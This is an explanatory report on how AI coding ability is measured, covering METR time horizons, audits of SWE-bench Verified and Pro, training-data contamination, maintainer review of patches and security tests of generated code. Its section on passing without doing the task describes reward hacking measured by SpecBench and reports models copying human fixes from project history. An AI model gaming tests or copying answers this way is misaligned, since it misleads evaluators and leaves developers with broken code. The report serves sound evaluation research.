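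The horizon's growth rate depends on the starting date. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every 196 days, a 3.6-fold increase per year. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days, a 6.9-fold increase per year. METR's estimate for the period from 2024 is 89 days, which would be a 17-fold increase per year, but that period is short and contains few models. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By February, Opus 4.6 had reached half that length.

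### Why METR distrusts its highest values

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people successfully completing just 5 of those and estimated the human times for the other 26. If a model solves nearly everything in the set, the task length at which its success curve falls to 50% depends on a handful of failures, and a few more or fewer can change it greatly. That's why the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the bottom.

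Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more in this range. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a curve-fitting mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of early models less. The January estimates in the table predate that correction, so those for the newest models are probably somewhat high.

The doubling time is more certain than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all wrong in the same way. If every human time were twice the correct value, for example, every horizon would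 also double, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would be more serious, and the reanalysis could not rule one out. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, raise a different problem with METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated that relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the progress from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in this easier range. The finding does not cast doubt on the later growth, which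 was in a range where METR's assumption fits well.

METR has since added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of this November update, and its full title adds that the capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

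### Private code and everyday work

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. Much of a programmer's work depends on knowing the company, its customers and a large body of existing code.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that this difference makes the time horizons badly misleading. Naam compares an extrapolation from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use in their own research. The extrapolation gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for September 2026. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

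A gap this large is hard to dismiss, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general capabilities index. METR did not measure it, and it lies in the range where METR considers its own measurements unreliable. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Still, the internal figures show that a long horizon on tidy tasks is a poor guide to how long a task a manager should hand over at work.

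Real-SWE, a September 2026 benchmark from Specific Labs, tests coding agents on ten tasks from private codebases that companies use in production. In one task, an agent has to repair a billing service that has stopped adding tax to invoices. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate for the buyer's address from an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers must never be charged tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the program has to report the problem and still issue the invoice. The agent gets all this in a one-paragraph instruction and has to find the relevant code and services itself.

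Specific Labs ran eight combinations of model and harness eight times on each task, 640 runs in all:

| Model and harness | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini CLI | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6, Grok Build | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Muse Code | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 18.8% |
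| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 16.2% |

The best score is 31 successes in 80 attempts. If every task were equally hard for Fable 5.1, the attempts would count as 80 independent trials, and the 95% margin of error would be about 11 points either way. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, repeated attempts at a task would add no information, and the margin would be about 30 points. The actual margin is between these two. So the top score could plausibly be 25% or 50% on a larger set of similar tasks, but a score near the 97% on SWE-bench Verified would be very surprising.

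The order of the models is less certain than the low scores. Four of them also appear in OpenAI's results for DeepSWE, where they scored within seven points of each other and Fable 5.1 came last, at 67.4%. On Real-SWE, Fable 5.1 came first and GPT-5.6 Sol scored less than half as much. DeepSWE may not test something that matters in company code, but Real-SWE's ten tasks could also happen to suit one model.

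The reason for the low Real-SWE scores is unclear. The models could not have trained on the private code, and they have to discover each company's rules and habits during the task. Specific Labs also describes its prompts as slightly underspecified. Any of these could lower the scores, or the ten tasks may just be hard. A useful follow-up would give experienced programmers from outside the companies the same instructions and see how many tasks they complete.

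### The causes that developers have documented

Developers have published good evidence on several causes of the improvement, mostly from experiments on older or smaller models.

Training on more code is the clearest cause of higher pass rates. It brought Codex to 28.8% on HumanEval and then Codex-S to 37.7%. In both steps, OpenAI changed the training data and kept the problems fixed, so the new data is the obvious explanation for the gains.

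The effect of instruction training on pass rates is less consistent. In August 2023, Meta published versions of its Code Llama models with and without this training. It raised the 13-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score from 36.0% to 42.7% but lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's from 48.8% to 41.5%. On HumanEval, a model has to continue a function, which it can do without instruction training. The main benefit of the training is probably that people can describe what they want in a conversation, which a completion benchmark does not measure.

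The open model DeepSWE-preview is a good example of reinforcement learning on test results because its developers used no other further training. They started with Qwen3-32B and had it work on real software issues as an agent, with a reward of 1 if its patch passed the tests and 0 otherwise. They reported that its SWE-bench Verified score rose from 23% to 42%. Bjarnason and colleagues later measured only 20% to 31% for the finished model in a different set-up, so the 42% does not carry over to every set-up. The developers' comparison still supports the claim that this kind of training works, since they measured the model before and after it.

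*Longer reasoning* became prominent with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. In simulated programming contests, o1 did better than 89% of human competitors, while GPT-4o did better than 11%. The two models differ in both training and length of reasoning. Comparisons of the same model at different effort settings come closer to isolating the effect of longer reasoning. On hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, high effort helped Claude Sonnet 5 a lot but Claude Opus 5 hardly at all.

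Agent loops can raise scores substantially without any change to the model. Better harnesses raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite about tenfold. Without a loop, a wrong guess about which file to edit ends the attempt. More recent work on harnesses deals with long tasks. When a conversation outgrows the text a model can process at once, the software usually replaces the earlier part with a summary, which can lose the reason that an attempted fix failed. OpenAI lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search the earlier text instead. OpenAI has documented how this works, but didn't report in its announcement how much the change adds to any coding score.

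### What remains inference

Developers of the newest models describe the causes of their improvement only in general terms. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to years of work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and does not divide the credit among them. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 describes abilities such as working for days and coordinating hundreds of other agents, but does not explain which changes in training made them possible. Nobody outside these companies can test how much each change contributed, because that would require versions of the models trained without it.

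Many observers nevertheless give reinforcement learning most of the credit for recent gains. Consistent with this view, Newsroom America notes that models have improved most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, and that this training is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. But benchmarks alone would produce some of this pattern, since most of them consist of tasks that a computer can mark. METR's results on open-ended work are better evidence because they include tasks that a computer cannot mark, though still only a few.

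The causes also depend on one another, so the improvement may not divide into separate contributions from each. An agent loop does little for a model that can't interpret error messages. Reinforcement learning with tests can teach a model to interpret them, but on tasks like those in SWE-bench, this training itself requires a loop in which the model can run code.

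## Audits of the benchmarks and of code that passed

A model's benchmark score is too low when the tests reject code that works, and too high when they accept code that doesn't. Scores are also too high when a model has seen the answers in training or finds a way to pass without doing the task.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), an early audit of HumanEval, used a system called EvalPlus to test generated programs on more inputs. EvalPlus has ChatGPT propose difficult inputs for each problem, alters them automatically to make many more, and compares the programs' outputs with those of the reference solution. It raised the average number of tests per problem from under 10 to 764.

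One HumanEval problem requires a function that returns a sorted list of the elements two lists share. ChatGPT's function sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which doesn't preserve order. It still passed HumanEval's few tests because its output happened to match the expected results. With the extra tests, the largest drop in pass@k among 26 models was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on k. Two open models that had not beaten ChatGPT on the original tests now did. Some of HumanEval's own reference solutions were also wrong.

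### Tests that reject working code

Programmers wrote SWE-bench's tests to confirm their own fixes, and some tests check details that nobody could learn from the issue. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, the issue is that a function ignores its "copy" setting. The test requires a warning with the exact wording that the programmers agreed on later, in a discussion that isn't given to the model.

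OpenAI tried to remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench when it put together SWE-bench Verified. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks. At least one reviewer thought the tests might reject valid solutions in 61.1% of the tasks, and at least one found the issue too vague in 38.3%. A serious objection from any one reviewer was enough to exclude a task, and OpenAI filtered out 68.3% of them.

Many unfair tests got through anyway. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI took the 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. In 26, the tests checked for features that the issue did not mention, and the other 7 had other problems.

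In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, a correct solution can fail the tests. The issue is a request for Pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this put part of the new code in a function called `get_annotation`. The test file imports that function by name, but the name isn't in the issue. If a model builds the same feature but calls its function something else, the import fails and the tests stop with an error before checking any diagrams.

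OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of all 500. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) had two language models read the issue and tests for each of the 500 tasks, and flagged a task only if both models concluded that the tests would reject some reasonable fix. It flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. On a validation set, the method caught 89% of the tasks that human reviewers had found unfair and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be fine.

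Aggarwal and Hu then tested the Verified flags by running code. They had a model loosen the suspect requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had originally failed only the tests for the issue itself, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. The difference is good evidence that many of the rejected patches were correct. If all of the 61% were correct, the top 30 agents would each gain 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. They treat this as an upper limit because a patch can pass a loosened test and still be wrong.

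Epoch AI, by contrast, describes Verified's error rate as relatively low. Whether that is fair depends on how people use the scores. Unfair tests in a sixth or a quarter of the tasks hardly affect a comparison between models that solve 33% and 75%, but they matter a lot when the scores are 96% and 97%.

### Tests that accept wrong code

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, checked whether SWE-bench Verified's tests accept incorrect patches. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents. GPT-5 then wrote extra tests for the code around each fix. It also wrote deliberately faulty patches and added tests to catch the ones that had been missed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 20%. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and the top agent's fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

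When Yu and colleagues read 100 of the rejected patches, they found faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35, which typically handled the main case and missed others. In a task from Django, for example, the code has to hand a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. Twenty-five patches did not convert the password to text, but they passed the original test because its password was already text.

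One could object that this new test is too strict, since the issue is about how to hand over the password, not what type it has. Yu and colleagues checked their tests for this problem and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks were too closely tied to the human fix. They corrected these tests before computing the results above. Without those 53 tasks, the average drop is 11.2 points.

It can be hard to decide whether a patch is wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an earlier audit, PatchDiff, of 877 passing patches from three systems. Running all the projects' available tests showed that 68 patches were wrong. Another 215 behaved differently from the human fix on some generated input. When the PatchDiff researchers examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand, they judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. An issue may not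 specify what should happen on an unusual input.

Weak tests inflate scores, and overly strict tests partly offset this. Stronger tests took 11 to 15 points off the top 30 agents' scores, while looser ones would add at most about 9 points for the typical agent. Together, these corrections would lower a score by roughly 2 to 15 points, so a 75% score from late 2025 would become 60% to 73%. The range is rough because nobody has applied both corrections to the same patches.

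### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for Verified, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing Pro's 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI, an automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Coding agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises this as about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared, so both counts would miss any flaw that the filter missed.

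Some flaws lower scores, such as overly strict tests and prompts that leave out a requirement. Tests that check too little of the requested feature raise scores, and the engineers found them in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents found them in 4.1%. When Yu and colleagues tried their stronger tests on 150 Pro tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified. Pro's tests are apparently no better than Verified's at catching wrong code, even though its tasks are harder.

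Datacurve, which has its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE, had published an audit of Pro in May. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether the patches worked. Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The rates for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

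Datacurve has a stake in this comparison, and its results depend on an AI judge. But other auditors also found that Pro rejects a lot of correct work. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%, partly because some tests require the exact class names that the original programmers chose.

### Answers in the training data

The issues and fixes in SWE-bench are public, and OpenAI warned when it released Verified in 2024 that models had probably trained on some of them. For the February 2026 audit, it had GPT-5 question three other models about each Verified task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue and the human fix, down to the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. GPT-5 had the answers and could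 have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest examples for such leaks.

A model's memory helps most where the tests are unfair, because it can supply details that the issue leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not ask for. The model recalled in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

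Recent scores support the same conclusion. A model that scores 97% on Verified fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 in which OpenAI found serious flaws. Surrounding code may have given away some of the missing details, but names like `get_annotation` are hard to guess, so memory probably explains much of the model's success on these tasks.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Aleithan and colleagues that, for 32.67% of successful patches, the solution was present in the text or comments of the issue being fixed.

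Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much models depend on knowing the projects. Human experts questioned models that could not see any code. For each model, they found evidence of leaked knowledge on more than 65% of Verified tasks, and on more than 18% the model could recall parts of the actual fix or tests. The team then disguised the projects without changing what the code did. They reworded issues, rearranged and rewrote code, and changed names throughout, so that Django's "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite". The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Of the individual changes, the new names caused the largest drop.

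The disguise might have made the tasks harder. To check this, Chen, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release, and it scored 17.3% with or without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise did not make the tasks harder, but a test of one model that solved about 19 tasks could easily miss a difference of a few points. Some of the drop on Verified also reflects ordinary familiarity with Django rather than memorised answers, and that familiarity is useful to people who work on Django.

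*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead removed tasks whose fixes were probably in a model's training data, based on whether each fix was still in the project's code at the training cutoff. For the best agent studied, 174 of the 500 tasks remained, and its score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%. Scores fell by 42.5% of their original value for 2023 models but by only 5.2% for 2025 models, which are stronger and can solve many of these tasks without having seen the answer.

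Scores dropped more on harder tasks. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, the scores of all top ten agents fell by at least a fifth. But only 21 to 25 such tasks remained after the filtering, so one or two more successes would have changed the result noticeably.

Some developers now correct for contamination themselves. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened three SWE-bench benchmarks for signs of memorisation and left the suspect tasks out of Claude Opus 4.7's headline scores.

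### Passing without doing the task

A model is "reward hacking" when it satisfies the measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to check. *SpecBench* (2026) tests coding agents for this by giving them a written specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination, as a real user would use them.

In *SpecBench*, every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code. *SpecBench* counts the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad, because an ordinary mistake can also make two features that work separately fail together. Either way, a developer who relies on the visible tests ends up with broken code.

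On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol often looked up the human fix in a project's history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions this way. Evaluators can easily prevent this once they know about it. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes all project history from after the issue and blocks network access.

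### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even a patch that passes the tests legitimately may not be good enough to merge. In its March 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks and decided whether they would merge each one or ask for changes. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

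The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change, though they may have recognised some of the human fixes.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%. Merge scores were on average 35 points below test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. The adjusted figures imply that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

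The 68% baseline is based on only 47 fixes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's error bars do not include. This uncertainty alone could put the adjusted gap anywhere from roughly 17 to 30 points, but it would not eliminate the gap.

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch did not fix the issue or contained bugs, it broke other code, or it worked but was too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality, while GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

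A patch rejected over style may still be correct, but objections to final details don't explain the whole gap. Maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and METR found a similar gap when it counted any patch rated above 80% as a success.

METR also converted the results into time horizons, using the benchmark's estimates of how long each task would take a person:

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | 50% time horizon, by tests | 50% time horizon, by maintainers |
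|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The horizons based on maintainers' decisions are much shorter, and METR considers this difference reliable. It does not trust the trend from one model to the next, because most of the tasks are similar in length.

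METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt with one harness and no chance to respond to feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a rejected change. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, and later ones may do better.

The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. They ignored missing tests, which favoured the models. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, who may just have been strict.

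METR assumed that maintainers would also reject the patches that failed the tests. In a small check of patches that were not chosen at random, maintainers would have merged a failed patch on only 1 of 27 issues. This supports METR's assumption but does not show that the tests were fair, because maintainers can reject a working patch over its quality. The result can therefore be consistent with the evidence that Verified's tests reject a lot of correct code.

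### How much of the progress is real

Most of the rise in SWE-bench Verified scores, from 33% in August 2024 to about 80% in late 2025, looks real. The correction for tests that are too weak or too strict is small compared with that rise, and it would probably lower the early scores too. Contamination cannot explain the rise either, because removing the suspect tasks lowers older models' scores proportionally more. Wu and colleagues also conclude that the benchmarks still reflect a genuine trend.

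Progress towards mergeable code was probably slower. In METR's sample, the number of patches that passed rose from 30 to 63 in about 15 months, or roughly 27 points a year. METR estimates that merge scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly. That is about two thirds as fast, though the true rate could be anywhere from a quarter as fast to equally fast. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year and was not statistically significant.

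The rise from about 80% to 97% on Verified is much weaker evidence of programming ability. If OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could not score above 84%. Newer benchmarks show that models have improved since late 2025, but Verified can no longer measure by how much.

Much of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro also remains when models cannot look up the fixes. But so many of its tasks are broken that its scores are a poor estimate of the share of real issues a model can fix.

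The share of passing patches that are wrong matters more than the trend to someone who merges code because it passes its tests. Yu and colleagues put that share at about one in five for late 2025.

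## Security tests of single functions across model generations

Models write working code far more often than they did in 2021. Researchers test whether the code has also become more secure by giving successive models the same short programming tasks and checking the results for particular weaknesses. They don't mention security in the request because programmers often don't.

OpenAI's researchers included a small test of this kind in the hazard analysis they published with Codex in July 2021. Nobody had vetted the public code in Codex's training data, so they expected the model to have learned insecure practices from it. They used five prompts to generate about 30,000 samples of code that sets up encryption, then checked the samples for RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits and for the AES cipher in ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so leaves patterns visible.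 Cryptographers advise against both. Codex often used these settings, and larger versions of the model were not clearly better than smaller ones.

The researchers suspected that Codex could write better code than it did. In a related experiment, they put programs with subtle bugs before HumanEval problems, and Codex's solutions got worse. Adding an instruction to write correct code did not remove the effect, which was stronger in larger models. A model trained to continue text tends to continue careless code with more careless code. Tests of two encryption settings provide only limited evidence about security in general, and the researchers called for a larger study of the most common weaknesses.

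### The early Copilot study

The next month, a larger study, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), tested GitHub Copilot on 89 short unfinished programs that a programmer could complete either securely or insecurely. Copilot suggested up to 25 completions for each, and about 40% of the resulting 1,689 programs were vulnerable.

The main experiment used 54 of these scenarios and covered 18 weakness types from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. Overall, 44% of the programs were vulnerable (50% in C and 38% in Python). Copilot's top suggestion, which a hurried programmer would probably accept, was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios. It was vulnerable in all three scenarios that tested for path traversal, the flaw in the invoice page that lets an outsider fetch files from other folders.

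The surrounding code greatly affected how often Copilot's completions were insecure. In one scenario, Copilot had to write code to check whether a web user was a moderator, and 11 of its 22 completions had a password or similar credential written directly into the code. After the researchers added a few lines that followed good practice by loading the database password from outside the program, only 1 of 22 did.

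Pearce and colleagues chose situations where the obvious answer could be insecure, so their 40% figure is not an estimate of how much ordinary Copilot code was vulnerable. A function that sorts a list, for example, offers few chances for a security mistake. But they checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted and counted unclear cases as safe, so they may have missed some vulnerable programs.

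*Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022) compares Copilot with human programmers. In 153 cases where a programmer had written a vulnerability, Copilot wrote the same flaw 33.3% of the time, the human fix 25.5% of the time, and something else in the remaining cases. Copilot couldn't have done worse than the programmers, because they had made the mistake in every case. The result therefore doesn't show how the two compare on code in general.

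### Why scanners are poor measures of security

Pearce and colleagues checked the code for most scenarios with the scanner CodeQL and the rest by hand. Their results could therefore include false alarms and omit real flaws, as scanner results usually do.

One of their scenarios asks for C code that turns three random numbers into text. Copilot's top suggestion set aside 32 characters for each number. The researchers counted this as vulnerable because a number of that type can take up 47 characters, and the excess would overwrite neighbouring memory. But the random numbers in this program come from a function that returns at most about 2.1 billion on common systems, so each needs at most 17 characters. The overflow could happen only if someone reused the code for larger numbers.

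Scanners also miss real flaws. Suppose a website should forward visitors only to addresses at example.com, but its code just checks whether the address contains "example.com". An attacker can put that text in the address of a different site. CodeQL's rule for this mistake covers only a few operations, such as Python's `in`, so it misses a program that makes the same check with Python's `find`.

Such misses can be very common. The comparison of CodeQL with human readers mentioned earlier comes from *SecurityEval Dataset* (Siddiq and Santos, 2022). Siddiq and Santos gave Copilot 130 Python prompts, each aimed at one of 75 weakness types, and checked the results with two scanners and by hand:

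| Method | Copilot samples with the targeted weakness |
|---|---|
| Bandit, a scanner for Python | 14 (10.8%) |
| CodeQL | 24 (18.5%) |
| Reading by the researchers | 96 (73.8%) |

About 82% of the programs would count as secure based on CodeQL alone, but 26% based on the researchers' reading. The 26% is not exact either, because people who look for a specific flaw in every sample may judge too strictly, and Siddiq and Santos did not confirm the flaws by attacking the programs.

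A scanner can still be useful for comparing models. Siddiq and Santos also tested the open model InCoder, and both CodeQL (15%) and the researchers (68%) found fewer flaws in its code than in Copilot's. But the comparison is fair only if the scanner misses about the same share of each model's flaws. That assumption is risky for models released years apart, because newer models write code in a different style.

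These early studies also did not test whether the code worked.

### CWEval and the functionality-security gap

CWEval, a benchmark from 2025, addresses both problems by running the code. It has 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 weakness types. The model receives an unfinished file with the first line of a function, a comment describing what the function should do, and the libraries it may use. CWEval then runs functional tests and a dynamic security test on the finished function. Each task comes with two sample solutions, one that passes only the functional tests and one that also passes the security test, to show that the tests can distinguish secure from insecure code.

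Log injection shows how code can pass a functional test and still be insecure. When the task is to write a message to a log with the time in front, a typical Python solution builds the line as `f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"`. A functional test that sends the message "hello" passes because the line appears in the log. But if the message contains a line break followed by text in the log's format, the log will contain a second entry for an event that never happened, such as a payment.

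A forged log entry can mislead people who later investigate an incident, but it doesn't let an attacker into the system. A high failure rate on log injection is therefore less alarming than the same rate on a weakness that exposes customers' files.

CWEval's measures build on pass@k. Suppose a model makes n attempts at a task, of which p work and b both work and pass the security test:

- *func@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts works: 1 − C(n−p, k) / C(n, k).
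- *func-sec@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts both works and is secure: 1 − C(n−b, k) / C(n, k).
- The *functionality-security gap* is func@k minus func-sec@k.
- The *conditional vulnerability rate* is the share of working programs that are insecure: (p − b) / p.

Suppose 9 of 10 programs work and 6 of those 9 are secure. For a single attempt, func@1 is 0.9 and func-sec@1 is 0.6, a gap of 0.3. The conditional vulnerability rate is 3/9, or 0.33, because 3 of the 9 working programs are insecure. With two attempts, func@2 is 1 and func-sec@2 is 1 − 6/45, or 0.87, so the gap shrinks to 0.13. With five attempts it disappears, because any five of the ten programs include at least one that works and is secure. As with pass@k, the extra attempts only help someone who can pick out the right program, so the single-attempt gap matters more to someone who checks only that the first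 answer works.

The gap can also make a weak model look good. If 4 of 10 programs work and 2 of those are secure, the gap is only 0.2, even though half of the working programs are insecure.

### Seven families of models

In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues published the largest study to use these measures. They tested 32 models from seven companies' families, generating 100 programs per task with each model, or 380,800 in all. For each family they followed three successive flagships, the company's main models at the time. The table shows how much the single-attempt gap changed from the first to the newest:

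| Family | First and newest flagship | Months apart | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | −17.5 points |
| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | 16 | −9.4 points |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | 5 | −5.6 points |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | 10 | −5.0 points |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | 11 | −4.6 points |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | 7 | −3.7 points |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | −2.7 points (not significant) |

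In every family, the newest flagship wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the first flagship did. But all the newest flagships still wrote some programs that worked but failed the security test. These made up between about 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the models' first answers.

Google's newer model produced secure code more reliably, even though the gap was nearly unchanged. Gemini 1.5 Pro's programs worked 69% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro's worked 94%. These figures and the gaps imply that the share of programs that were both working and secure rose from about 38% to 66%, while the share of working programs that were insecure fell from about 45% to 30%. The gap hardly moved because the newer model also produced many more working programs, some of which were insecure.

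OpenAI's improvement came early. GPT-5, released in August 2025, already had a gap 20.5 points narrower than GPT-4o's and slightly narrower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol a year later. Progress in other families was also uneven. With 50 attempts allowed, the middle flagships of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot had significantly wider gaps than their first flagships. A developer who upgraded at that point could have received less secure code on some tasks.

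Companies also sell smaller, cheaper models alongside their flagships. Santos de Moura and colleagues made 22 comparisons between the two and found a significant difference in nine, with the smaller model less secure in eight of these. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash's programs work nearly as often as V4 Pro's but are less often secure, so a developer who only checks that they work would hardly notice a difference. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose single-attempt gap was about 5 points narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

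Some of the improvement could come from contamination, because CWEval came out before most of these models and they may have trained on its tasks. But contamination can't explain why so many weaknesses remain.

### Weaknesses that persist and weaknesses that return

Nearly all working programs in the log injection tasks were insecure, regardless of the model's family, size or release. The results were almost as bad for HTTP response splitting, where a program leaves line breaks in the headers that a web server sends before a page. An attacker can use these line breaks to add headers or replace the page.

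The models can probably avoid both vulnerabilities, since the fix is a single step, removing the line breaks. GPT-5 did this in more than half of its working programs in the HTTP response splitting tests, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that gain.

Results for other weaknesses differed between model families. Cross-site scripting occurs when a program puts a visitor's text into a web page without neutralising it, so that other visitors' browsers may run it as code. OpenAI's newest flagship avoided this weakness in all its working programs, and models from Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax also improved a lot. Qwen's models still failed almost every time, and Moonshot's got worse.

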